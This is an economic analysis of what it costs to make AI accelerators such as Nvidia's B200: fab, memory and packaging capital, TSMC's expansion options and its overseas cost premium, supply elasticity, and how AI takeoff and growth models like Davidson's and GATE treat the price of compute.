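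Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* provides estimates that can replace most of the assumptions. It puts the two logic chips at $900, the memory at $2,900 and the packaging at $1,100. Failed packages add about $1,000, because the chips and memory inside them can't be recovered. Power components, the circuit board and assembly account for the remaining $500 or so.

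In its account of the method, Epoch AI bases the logic cost on a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of 40% to 70%, most likely around 60%. At $900 for two chips, a wafer must yield about 38 good chips, fewer than the 50 in the illustrative case. The allowance for failed packages implies that about 79% of packages work, so each B200 that Nvidia can sell uses up the logic chips and memory of about 1.26 processors.

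The table applies these figures to the earlier estimates of capital intensity, with a 25% charge and a fully used fab. Nvidia makes the B200 on a 5 nm-class process, so the last two rows are hypothetical. They assume the same design and yield on newer wafers costing $20,000 and $30,000.

| Node and source of capital estimate | Capital charge per wafer | Fab capital per accelerator | Share of production cost |
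|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm, CSET | $4,200 | $280 | 4% |
| 5 nm, Creative Strategies | $6,700 | $440 | 7% |
| 3 nm, IBS | $8,300 | $550 | 8% |
| 2 nm, IBS | $11,700 | $780 | 11% |

Fab capital therefore makes up 4% to 7% of the B200's production cost, slightly less than in the illustrative case. The lower yield raises the amount per accelerator, but 5 nm capacity costs less than the $40,000 per yearly wafer assumed in that case. At 80% utilisation, each amount of fab capital in the table would rise by a quarter.

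Doubling the capital cost of a 5 nm fab would add $280 to $440 to the cost of making a B200, or about 1% of the $30,000 to $40,000 sale price that Epoch AI reports. The increase would be a smaller share of the installed cost, although the $50,000 figure used above is an assumption. Epoch's component estimates leave out networking, host processors, cooling, power and buildings.

Fab capital's share of chip cost will probably rise as AI chips move to newer nodes. Nvidia's Rubin will use a 3 nm process, according to Epoch AI. But a chip with more memory than the B200 would cost more in total, so fab capital might account for less than the table's 8%.

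Packaging failures raise the fab capital in each accelerator that reaches a customer. If the packaging yield improved from 79% to 95%, each B200 would need 17% less wafer capacity. For Nvidia, that would save as much fab capital as a 17% cut in the price of fabs. Epoch's estimate of the cost of failed packages ranges from $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to packaging yields from about 90% down to 69%.

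AI chips also use little leading-edge capacity relative to the money spent on AI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's foundries shipped about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used 10% to 12% of them, or roughly 380,000 to 460,000 wafers. The illustrative fab could have made all of those four companies' wafers. At the 5 nm capital intensities in the table, that capacity would cost $6 billion to $12 billion to build. The four companies spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025 alone.

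### The capital behind memory and packaging

A B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, compared with 80 in the H100. Epoch AI assumes this memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Memory makers produce it in their own expensive fabs, and advanced packaging also needs cleanrooms and precise machines.

Memory is the largest component cost across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Logic stayed at 13% to 14%, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

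These shares measure what chip designers pay, so the part that covers their suppliers' capital has to be estimated. If the user cost of the memory maker's plant and tools is 30% of the memory's price, slightly above TSMC's company-wide 26%, then the memory in a B200, including the stacks lost in failed packages, carries about $1,100 of capital cost. That is 2.5 to 4 times as much as the logic chips carry.

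TSMC's capital budget for 2026 can be used for a rough check of packaging costs. The company plans to spend 10% to 20% of it, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Epoch AI's sources expect TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that most AI processors use, to grow by about 30,000 wafers during the year. If all of that spending went to expanding CoWoS, each added wafer of yearly capacity would cost $17,000 to $36,000.

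At a 25% charge, this comes to between $4,200 and $8,900 per packaging wafer, compared with a price of about $17,000 for the type the B200 uses. The real cost is probably lower, because the budget also pays for testing, masks and capacity that will open after 2026. A 30% capital share is therefore plausible for packaging as well.

| Part of a B200 | Price Nvidia pays, including failed packages | Capital cost within it |
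|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | $1,140 | $280–440 |
| Memory | $3,660 | $1,100 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $330 |
| Other parts | $500 | Not estimated |
| Total | $6,400 | $1,710–1,870 |

Adding memory and packaging raises the capital share from 4–7% of production cost to 27–29%. If the capital share of memory and packaging prices were 20% instead of 30%, the overall share would fall to about 19%, and at 40% it could reach 37%. The memory assumption matters most, because memory accounts for more than half of the production cost once the cost of failed packages is included.

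A cost model that includes only leading-edge logic fabs would therefore miss most of the capital behind an AI chip. It would also miss the effect of memory capacity prices. If memory capacity became twice as expensive, the B200's production cost would rise by about 17%, compared with at most 7% if the price of logic wafer capacity doubled.

### What buyers pay and what society uses up

An AI company deciding how many accelerators to order needs to know the price, because it has to pay Nvidia $35,000 for a B200 even if making one costs far less. An economist working out what a country gives up for another accelerator needs the resource cost, which excludes the profits that companies along the supply chain earn above a normal return.

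Nvidia's gross profit on a $35,000 B200 is about $28,600, or 82% of the price. Most of its Blackwell revenue comes from servers and racks that contain other parts, so its actual margin on this generation is probably lower. Epoch AI puts the company's overall gross margin at about 73%. The $28,600 is a transfer from Nvidia's customers to its shareholders, employees and tax authorities, rather than the cost of resources used to make the accelerator.

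Part of the gross profit pays for work such as designing the chip and writing its software. A study of the whole AI industry should count these resource costs, but they hardly change when Nvidia makes one more B200, so they don't belong in the marginal cost of a chip that has already been designed.

The $6,400 production cost also includes suppliers' profits, because it is the sum of the prices Nvidia pays them. In 2025, TSMC's operating profit was 42% of revenue after deducting a 9.5% return on the book value of its plant. That figure is somewhat too high if the book value understates what the plant is worth. Deducting the same return on the original cost of all the plant, including everything TSMC has written off, lowers it to 30%.

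TSMC receives about $2,240 of a B200's production cost, for logic and packaging. Subtracting a profit of 30% to 42% of that amount lowers the chip's total cost to between $5,500 and $5,700. Assuming memory makers earn similar profits, subtracting those as well lowers the resource cost to between $3,900 and $4,700. Subtracting toolmakers' profits would lower it slightly further.

| Cost of one B200 | Amount | Logic fab capital | All chipmaking capital |
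|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cost (assumed) | $50,000 | 0.6–0.9% | 3–4% |
| Sale price | $35,000 | 0.8–1.3% | 5% |
| Production cost | $6,400 | 4–7% | 27–29% |
| Resource cost (estimated) | $3,900–4,700 | 6–11% | 37–48% |

Fab capital's share of an AI chip's cost thus depends on whether cost means the purchase price or the resources used to make the chip. Logic fabs account for about 1% of the purchase price. They account for at most around 10% of the resource cost, though all chipmaking capital together may account for over a third. A model that treats the purchase price as the resource cost would overstate the labour, material and capital used to make an accelerator by a factor of seven to nine.

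Subsidies create a smaller gap in the opposite direction. In 2025 TSMC received NT$76 billion in government grants for property, plant and equipment, about 6% of what it spent on them. The grants lower TSMC's cost of building a fab, but construction still uses the same steel, machines and labour, so the resource cost should include the part taxpayers fund.

The effect of costlier fabs on prices also depends on whether Nvidia and TSMC maintain their high profit margins. In the illustrative case, doubling fab capital adds $500 to the cost of an accelerator. If Nvidia kept the same ratio of price to production cost, the price would rise by about $2,700. If TSMC also kept a gross margin of two-thirds, it would charge Nvidia about $1,500 more instead of $500 more, and the final price would rise by about $8,100, or 23%.

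Such a large increase is unlikely, because each company would have to keep its percentage margin without losing many sales. The fall in TSMC's margin as 2 nm production grows suggests the company doesn't immediately pass on the full cost of a new node with its usual markup. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also attributes the lower third-quarter margin to 2 nm shipments.

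When accelerators are scarce, their price depends on how much buyers will pay for the limited supply. A rise in fab costs may then reduce profits without changing the price. Higher costs would raise the price later if they led companies to build fewer fabs.

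## What the next unit of wafer capacity costs

A chipmaker can produce more wafers by running its existing lines harder, converting an older line, putting tools in an empty building or building a new fab. The cheapest option needs almost no new capital, while the most expensive can need much more than the illustrative fab's $40,000 per wafer of yearly capacity.

### Four ways to add wafers

If a line has idle machines, making one more wafer adds only the cost of materials, energy, maintenance and perhaps some overtime. TSMC's operating costs other than depreciation were about 26% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a wafer that sells for $20,000 would cost about $5,000 to make, excluding depreciation. The real figure is lower because the 26% includes research.

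Once the busiest machines are full, the fab has to get more out of them by cutting downtime or scheduling wafers better. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C. C. Wei says using AI in the company's own fabs raises productivity by 1% or 2%, and calls the gain free. In the illustrative fab, that would add 500 to 1,000 wafers a month, which would otherwise take $240 million to $480 million of new capacity, but gains of this kind soon run out.

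Converting an older line in the illustrative fab requires $10,500 of new tools per wafer of annual capacity if 65% of the old tools can be reused, and $21,000 if only 30% can. The company also loses the wafers that the line used to make. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, which sell for $2,500 more than 5 nm wafers at Epoch AI's median prices. At a 25% user cost, $10,500 of new tools costs about $2,600 a year, so converting a line that is running at full capacity would only about break even. Conversion makes more sense if the older line has spare capacity, or if TSMC wants to keep its 3 nm customers from leaving.

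Spare 5 nm capacity is limited, because that node still brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. Converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm also adds less AI computing power than the new 3 nm wafers provide, because the 5 nm wafers they replace could have carried AI chips too.

A company with an empty fab building has already paid for the shell and only has to decide whether to buy the tools. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and was installing tools in October, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027. Cleanroom space and tool deliveries limit how much capacity it can add. To free more space, TSMC plans to close two old fabs that process smaller wafers, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

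Capacity that needs a new building takes the longest to add. Wei says that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Building at an established site can be faster because roads, water treatment, suppliers and engineers are already there. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and expects volume production in the first half of 2028. The possible fab on empty land in Brazos County, Texas, would not make chips until 2031.

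| Way to add wafers | New capital per yearly wafer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing lines harder | Close to zero | The busiest machines |
| Convert an older line | $10,500–21,000 | Demand for the older node |
| Equip an existing building | $30,000 | Cleanroom space and tool deliveries |
| Build a new fab | $40,000, or up to $66,700 in Arizona | Land, permits, builders and tools |

All the amounts come from the illustrative fab except the last, which comes from TSMC's 2022 plan for Arizona. A company that takes the cheap options first is left with the expensive ones, so the average cost of its capacity is a poor guide to the cost of the next unit. In 2026 TSMC is using all four options at once, which suggests that the cheap ones alone can't meet demand.

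New capacity is also often built for a newer node. TSMC says capacity for 1,000 wafers a month needs substantially more capital at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will need even more at A14, the node it plans for 2028. The company gives no figures, so its statement supports the direction of IBS's estimates but doesn't confirm the 40% increase.

### The premium for building outside Taiwan

Estimates of the American cost premium range from under 10% to over 100%, largely because they measure different things.

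The premium is most visible in construction. TSMC's 2022 Arizona plan came to $66,700 per wafer of yearly capacity, 67% more than the illustrative fab. In Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*, TechInsights analyst Dan Hutcheson says TSMC paid so much because this was its first overseas fab in decades, on a new site with a new and sometimes unskilled workforce. Other people familiar with the process told the publication that an American fab does not cost twice as much as a Taiwanese one.

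The premium on a finished wafer is much smaller, because toolmakers sell the same machines everywhere. Hutcheson estimates that processing a wafer costs just under 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. According to TechInsights, equipment makes up well over two-thirds of wafer cost and labour less than 2%, so even a labour-cost gap of roughly 200% adds at most four percentage points to the premium.

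A fab can cost much more to build without making its wafers much more expensive. If the illustrative fab's building and services cost $12 billion instead of $6 billion and last 20 years, the extra $6 billion adds about $1,100 to the cost of each wafer at a 9.5% required return. That is an increase of about 8% for a wafer that otherwise costs $15,000 ($10,000 for capital and $5,000 for running the fab).

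In an exchange TechInsights published in April 2025, a reader challenged Hutcheson's figure because TechInsights' own cost model shows a wafer costing more than twice as much in Arizona. Hutcheson replied that the lower figure compares two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity and equipment, built at the same time. The real Arizona fab competes with Fab 18 in Tainan, which is larger and has probably written off some of its tools. The like-for-like figure is therefore the right one for choosing where to build the next fab. The higher figure compares new capacity with old, and some of that gap comes from accounting rather than from the use of more resources.

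A customer's estimate falls between the two. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, expected chips from Arizona to cost AMD "more than 5% but less than 20%" extra compared with similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). That is the premium AMD pays, and TSMC may absorb part of the extra cost.

TSMC's profit margin suggests that production costs more in its new overseas fabs than in Taiwan. The company expects those fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. Assuming they bring in 10% of revenue, their margin must be about 20 points below that of the Taiwanese fabs. With a company-wide margin of 66%, production costs would take about 52% of revenue abroad and 32% in Taiwan, a premium of roughly 60%. This premium includes temporary startup costs, and it would be smaller if the overseas fabs brought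 in a larger share of revenue.

| Measure | Premium over Taiwan | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per yearly wafer | Up to 67% | TSMC's 2022 Arizona plan and the illustrative fab |
| Wafer cost, Hutcheson | Under 10% | Two identical new fabs |
| Wafer cost, TechInsights' model | Over 100% | Actual fabs of different age and size |
| Price to AMD | 5–20% | Similar chips |
| Production cost implied by TSMC's margin | About 60% | Overseas fabs during start-up and Taiwanese fabs |

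Some of the premium should shrink with experience. TSMC said in January 2026 that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's, and it expects a larger cluster of fabs there to lower costs. But it also expects the loss of margin to grow to three or four points over the next several years, as more American fabs start up. This doesn't necessarily mean a higher premium per wafer, because the loss would grow that much with the same 20-point gap if overseas fabs came to supply 15% to 20% of revenue.

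A wafer cost premium of 10% to 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-run American fab past its start-up period. The 67% capital cost premium is better treated as an upper estimate because it reflects the problems of a first project.

A government would have to pay 40% of the $66,700 capital cost to bring it down to $40,000 and offset the whole premium. TSMC says its overseas decisions depend on customers' needs and a necessary level of government support. Its reported margins may already benefit from that support, in which case they understate the extra resources that overseas fabs use.

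### Scarce workers, scarce tools and new entrants

Companies that expand at the same time compete for the same cleanroom builders, process engineers and machines. The first to hire can choose experienced people, while those that hire later have to pay more or train newcomers. A second fab on a site can use the people who learned on the first, which is one reason Wei expects Arizona's costs to improve.

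The supply of tools seems to have tightened during 2026. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it prepares capacity with toolmakers well in advance. By October it called equipment supply tight, though it kept its investment budget. Less obvious equipment can also run short. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed more testing machines than expected, so TSMC had to spend more on those.

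A new entrant also usually starts with a low yield. If an established firm gets 48 good chips from a wafer and an entrant gets 24, the entrant needs $1,667 of capital per good chip of yearly output, twice the established firm's $833. It also needs twice as much material and labour per good chip. Customers need two to three years to learn a new process and design products for it, Wei says, so a finished fab can be partly unused.

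Elon Musk's Terafab, a project of SpaceX and Tesla, avoids the last problem by making chips for its owners. Jin (2026), in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*, reported in August that construction had begun and that total investment could reach $119 billion. The headline figure in ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) is only the initial capital investment in a plant with 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. SpaceX's application listed $55 billion for the initial phases.

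Musk aims for Terafab to begin volume production in 2028 and eventually produce 1 terawatt of computing power a year, on a schedule he called "very aggressive" (Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026)). By Wei's rule, a fab begun in August 2026 would be ready in 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Terafab could produce some chips in 2028, but as a newcomer it would have to match the fastest experienced builders.

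The terawatt is much harder to reconcile with the budget. At the yields assumed earlier, a wafer provides 24 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together use 24 kilowatts. A terawatt would therefore take about 42 million wafers a year, 11 times the world's 2025 shipments at 3 and 5 nm. Making that many would require about 70 of the illustrative fabs, which would cost $1.7 trillion. The $119 billion would pay for only five, enough for roughly 70 gigawatts a year. Counting the power for cooling and networking would reduce the number of wafers needed, but not by a factor of 14. Either the terawatt is a distant goal or the project will cost far more than $119 billion.

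An entrant can avoid years of low yield by having an experienced company run the plant. In its talks with Terafab, TSMC insists on running the plant itself, but the two had not reached an agreement as of October. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) attributes TSMC's bargaining power to its scale and its lead in process technology. An agreement could spare Terafab a lot of wasted silicon, but that bargaining power could let TSMC keep much of the saving.

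### When the whole industry expands faster

The price of new capacity depends on how fast the industry as a whole adds it. A simple supply curve expresses this:

price of new capacity = original price × (new rate of additions ÷ original rate)^(1/ε)

The elasticity of supply, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the rate of additions can grow for each 1% rise in price, for small changes. If ε is 2, doubling the rate of additions multiplies the price by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. This factor is the expansion premium. A higher ε means suppliers can expand more easily, so the premium is smaller.

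Suppose the industry normally builds five illustrative fabs a year at $24 billion each. If it builds ten instead and ε is 2, each costs $33.9 billion, or 1.41 times the original price. A small company that orders one of the ten pays this higher price and can ignore its own effect on the market.

A single buyer of all ten can't ignore that effect. With nine fabs, the price would have been $32.2 billion each. The tenth costs $33.9 billion and also adds $1.7 billion to the price of each of the other nine, so it raises the total bill by about $50 billion. For a very small addition, the exact formula is:

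marginal outlay = price × (1 + 1/ε)

With ε at 2, the result is 1.41 × 1.5, or 2.12 times the original price. Even before the expansion, a sole buyer's marginal outlay would be 1.5 times the price, because each extra order raises the price of all its other orders.

TSMC lies between these cases. If it spends about three-quarters of its 2026 budget on tools, it buys roughly a third of the $133 billion of equipment that SEMI projects for 300-millimetre fabs. A buyer with a third of the market bears only a third of the price increase it causes, if other companies don't change their orders. The next table shows the cost of one more unit after additions double, as a multiple of the original price.

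| ε | Small buyer | Buyer with a third of the market | Single buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

A government planning a national build-out, or a group of companies that coordinate their orders, should use a figure closer to the last column. When many companies decide independently, each acts on the first column, even though their combined orders raise the price for all of them.

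### What evidence could establish ε

To estimate ε, an economist would need to know how much faster the industry added capacity and how much that raised the cost of an identical fab. Total spending isn't enough, because it combines price and quantity.

TSMC's budget shows how much the estimate of ε depends on the assumed increase in the price of capacity. The company spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and plans to spend about $62 billion in 2026, an increase of 52%. If its spending is typical of the industry and the price of the same capacity rose by 5%, additions rose by 44% and ε is about 7.5. If the price rose by 10%, ε is 3.4, and if it rose by 20%, ε is 1.3. The shift to 2 nm makes the estimate even less reliable, because each wafer needs more capital even if tool prices don't change.

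The closest thing to direct evidence is Wei's answer in July 2026 when an analyst asked why TSMC had raised its budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion. Wei gave customer demand as the most important reason and inflation in tool prices as the second. If demand accounts for more than half of the increase, capacity additions rose proportionally more than prices, so ε is above 1. But Wei gave no breakdown, and some of the inflation could reflect better machines or general cost increases that would have happened without the rush to expand.

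ASML's experience suggests a higher ε for moderate expansions. Hsiao reported that ASML is raising output by about 30% a year without new cleanrooms. Doubling output in one year would require more space, workers and precision parts all at once. The supply curve probably slopes gently at first and steeply later, so a single ε is a simplification. The value of ε should also be higher over five years than over one, because suppliers have time to build factories.

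Better estimates would require contract prices for unchanged tool models, along with delivery times, construction bids and engineers' wages, over several booms and slumps. The best evidence would come from periods when chip demand changed for reasons unrelated to toolmakers' costs. Delivery times matter because a supplier may make customers wait instead of raising prices, as TSMC does. Wei described the gap between demand and supply as very big but rejected sudden price increases of four or five times because they would drive customers out of business. A study based only on prices would miss such shortages and overestimate ε.

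An ε of 2 is a plausible assumption for a fast expansion over a year or two, but the available evidence fits values from 1 to 5.

### Higher costs or higher profits

A higher price for capacity can reflect more labour and materials, larger profits for suppliers, or both. In the earlier example, going from five fabs a year to ten raises total spending by $219 billion, from $120 billion to $339 billion. If suppliers compete and the price always equals the production cost of the last fab, the five extra fabs use about $146 billion of resources. That averages $29 billion each, with each fab costing more than the one before because it needs scarcer workers and less suitable factories. The other $73 billion is extra profit, mostly on the five fabs that suppliers would have built anyway.

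If production costs stayed at $24 billion per fab and suppliers charged as much as buyers would pay, the extra fabs would use only $120 billion of resources, and the remaining $99 billion would be profit. A fab buyer would pay the same price whether or not production costs rose, but the last fab would use $33.9 billion of resources if they rose and $24 billion if they didn't. The single buyer's figure of 2.12 is never the resource cost for the world as a whole, because it includes extra payments for fabs that were already planned. A country that imports its tools loses those extra payments to foreigners, so its government would have reason to count them.

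Memory makers are an extreme example of profits rising in a shortage. Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, so its prices are about seven times its production costs. If its margin was 40% before the shortage (an assumed figure) and its production costs per chip haven't changed, its prices have more than quadrupled.

Profits and production costs also change differently over time. High profits encourage suppliers to expand and rivals to enter, which should eventually lower prices. This happens slowly for memory and perhaps hardly at all for EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor. Costs due to scarce skills fall only as suppliers train more people. A model that extends the premium far into the future should therefore separate profits from production costs, using evidence such as suppliers' margins on unchanged products.

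### Investing before the demand is certain

A company may also wait to build a fab until it expects returns well above the ordinary user cost. If demand collapses, it can't recover most of the money, because other chipmakers would be trying to sell similar tools at the same time. Waiting lets it learn more before it commits the money.

Suppose the illustrative fab, which costs $24 billion, will be worth $48 billion if AI demand stays strong and $12 billion if it doesn't. If the company had to build now or never, it would build whenever the chance of strong demand was above one in three. Now suppose it can wait a year, learn whether demand will be strong, and build only if it will be. With a 10% discount rate, building at once is better only if the chance of strong demand is above 85%.

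A company loses more by waiting when competitors can take its customers. If a fab built a year later would be worth only $40 billion even with strong demand, the company should build now if the chance of strong demand is above 56%. At 56%, the fab's expected value is $32.1 billion, or 34% more than it costs. If yearly earnings rise in proportion to value, the fab has to earn about 33% of its price each year instead of the 25% user cost, which is equivalent to raising the required return from 10% to about 18%.

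TSMC's executives describe both sides of this choice. In January 2026, Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and said that a careless investment would be a disaster for the company. He had spent months questioning cloud companies about their returns and finances. Yet in October he said TSMC didn't want to leave business to others, and by then the company had raised its budget for the year by $8 billion since January.

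TSMC would overbuild if it simply added up its customers' forecasts, because two companies can each sincerely expect to win most of the same market. In July Wei said that every customer tells the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now sends its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, to make sure that customers will use the chips.

Long construction times make forecasting harder. A fab approved at the end of 2026 may not reach full output until sometime between 2029 and 2031. Wei expects demand to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

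Companies can limit their losses by delaying tool purchases, which account for $18 billion of the illustrative fab's $24 billion cost. Tools that can serve several nodes also lower the risk, because the company can move them to whichever node has customers. A customer that commits in advance to buying wafers takes on part of the risk, so the foundry can accept a lower expected return.

The return TSMC requires on a new fab is difficult to infer from its profits. The company aims for a return on equity in the high twenties of percent, averaged over good and bad years, and earned 45.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Those returns include profits from older plants and from a strong market position, as well as compensation for risk. They are well above the 9.5% rate at which TSMC discounted cash flows in its accounts, but the difference does not measure the return it needs to build the next fab.

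## How economic models of AI price additional computing power

Economic models of AI rarely include wafers or fabs. In most, computing power has a price, and any amount can be bought at that price. In some, buying faster raises the price. This approach to pricing draws on older work in economics on how to measure capital when each new machine is better than the last.

### How a more expensive machine can be cheaper capital

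*Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) studied how much of America's post-war growth came from more efficient capital goods. Investment-specific technological change is progress that an economy gets only by buying new equipment. A better chip is an example because it does not improve the chips already installed, whereas a better algorithm can speed up both old and new chips.

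Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, express the idea in one equation:

yearly change in k = i × q − δ × k

The capital stock, k, is measured by what it can do, and investment, i, is measured in the consumption people give up. One unit of investment buys q units of effective capital, and a share δ (delta) of the stock wears out each year. In a competitive market, a unit of effective capital costs p = 1/q.

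A machine's price can rise while the price of effective capital falls, as happened with ASML's recent EUV machines. Their average price rose by 28%, but the newest model is 37.5% faster, so the price of a given amount of printing fell by about 7%. *The new view of growth and business cycles*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives a similar example, in which the equipment needed to make the same number and quality of bicycles cost fewer restaurant meals in 1998 than in 1958. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate that equipment prices fell by 4% a year relative to consumer goods over the post-war period.

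For fabs, q falls if output is measured in wafers but rises if it is measured in computing power. By IBS's estimates, $1 million buys the capacity to process 30 wafers a year at 3 nm but only 21 at 2 nm. Measured by computing power, the price of effective fab capital fell by 21% to 28% a year between Nvidia's V100 in 2017 and its H100 in 2022.

Much of that fall came from better chip design. If output is measured in transistors, the price of effective fab capital fell by only 9% to 17% a year over the same period. A model that attributed the whole gain in computing power to fab equipment would overstate the effect of investing in fabs.

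The rule p = 1/q also depends on competition, which is weak in the market for AI chips. Suppose a chip designer's gross margin rises from 60% to 75% while the chip and its production cost stay the same. The price rises by 60%, and an economist applying the rule would wrongly conclude that the technology for making chips had worsened. Price indexes have other problems. Hobijn has examined whether the measured fall in equipment prices is a statistical artefact, and Gourio and Rognlie (2020) show that price trends differ greatly between types of equipment. The 4% average is therefore a poor guide to the price of AI chips.

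### Davidson's limit on the growth of spending

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presents the Full Takeoff Model. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The largest training run determines what AI can do:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

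A FLOP is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Software is an index of how much better algorithms have become at using each FLOP. The companion *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models the economy with separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and computing.

Computing gets cheaper through research. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. A 20% increase in cumulative spending would therefore raise FLOP per dollar about 2.5-fold.

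Rapid expansion carries no extra cost in this model, since twice the money always buys twice the computing power. Davidson instead limits how fast spending can grow. Once investors recognise AI's potential, world spending on computing doubles about every three years. This growth rate is a guess based on recent growth in chip revenue, the time needed to build a fab and wartime growth in munitions production. The model also includes a delay before better chip designs reach production, partly because some need upgraded or new fabs, but it doesn't include a limited stock of fabs that could run out.

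The limit looks too strict for the past two years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, so the computing bought each year grows about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold annual growth for AI chips since 2024, which was possible partly because manufacturers could shift wafers from other products to AI chips.

Davidson tested the model with 10,000 simulations, each using parameters drawn at random from ranges. The table shows the results, along with those of a second set of simulations that assumed AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need far less computing power to train.

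| Simulation result | Main assumptions | Lower training requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 20% to 100%, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100%, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Years from 20% to 100%, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Median year of reaching 100% | 2043 | 2034 |

The *Description* gives slightly different medians of 3.6 years and 2045.

Davidson also varied the parameters one at a time. The training requirement had the largest effect on the length of the transition, followed by the gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% levels. Growth in chip spending is not among the seven parameters Davidson lists as most important. This is only weak evidence that chip supply matters little, because the test varied spending growth only within Davidson's own range and fab shortages can't occur in the model. Davidson's strongest case for a slow transition does include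 the difficulty of expanding fab production.

### GATE's rising cost of rapid growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. Investment in computing covers chips, fabs and data centres together. The stock of computing follows the same equation as Greenwood and Jovanovic's capital stock:

yearly change in Q = I × H − δ × Q

Q is the computing stock, in FLOP a year, and I is the investment that remains after adjustment costs. H is the computing that a dollar buys, also in FLOP a year, and δ is the share of the stock lost each year. The 30% default for δ comes from a study of 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer. The processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

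Research raises H over time:

yearly growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

R is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ (theta) sets how productive it is. The exponent φ (phi) makes progress harder as chips improve, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending helps. The last factor, Λ, falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a physical limit, set by default at 100,000 times H's starting value.

With the default settings, H grows by 27.5% a year at first. Doubling research spending raises that to only about 30%. Once H has risen tenfold, the initial level of research spending produces growth of about 18%. A rise in the cost of fabs could enter this equation only indirectly, as slower growth in H.

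*GATE* also makes it more expensive to expand quickly. Let x be the computing added in a year as a share of the existing stock, or I × H ÷ Q. Total spending is then:

spending = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1)

The adjustment timescale, a, is measured in years, and χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise. Differentiating with respect to I gives the cost of one more unit, as a multiple of the price without adjustment costs:

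marginal cost multiple = (1 + a × x)^(χ − 1)

The defaults are 2 years for a and 4 for χ. The timescale is based on VerWey's finding, from 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, that fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent is a judgement. *GATE* uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that costs rise more steeply for computing because the chip supply chain is hard to expand.

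The results are extremely sensitive to a and χ. The next table applies the formula to *GATE*'s defaults and to the ends of its ranges (1 to 4 years for a, 3 to 5 for χ).

| Computing added in a year, share of stock | Lowest settings | Default | Highest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (only replaces losses) | 1.7 | 4.1 | 23 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 8.0 | 81 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 27 | 625 |
| 126% (stock grows 2.6-fold) | 5.1 | 43 | 1,300 |

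The last row matches Epoch AI's estimate of how much the world's stock of AI computing grew over the past year. At that growth rate, the marginal cost multiple ranges from 5 to 1,300. Even a stock that isn't growing has a multiple of 4.1 at the default settings, because the adjustment cost also applies to replacements.

*GATE*'s starting values imply a similar premium. The model begins with spending of $200 billion a year and a price based on an Nvidia H100 at about $40,000. If the initial stock is the 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI in the model, the stock grows 2.7-fold in the first year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. But the $200 billion buys only as much computing as $13 billion would at the H100 price, with adjustment costs accounting for the other 94%. This implies an effective price about 15 times the market price of an H100, far more than buyers actually paid.

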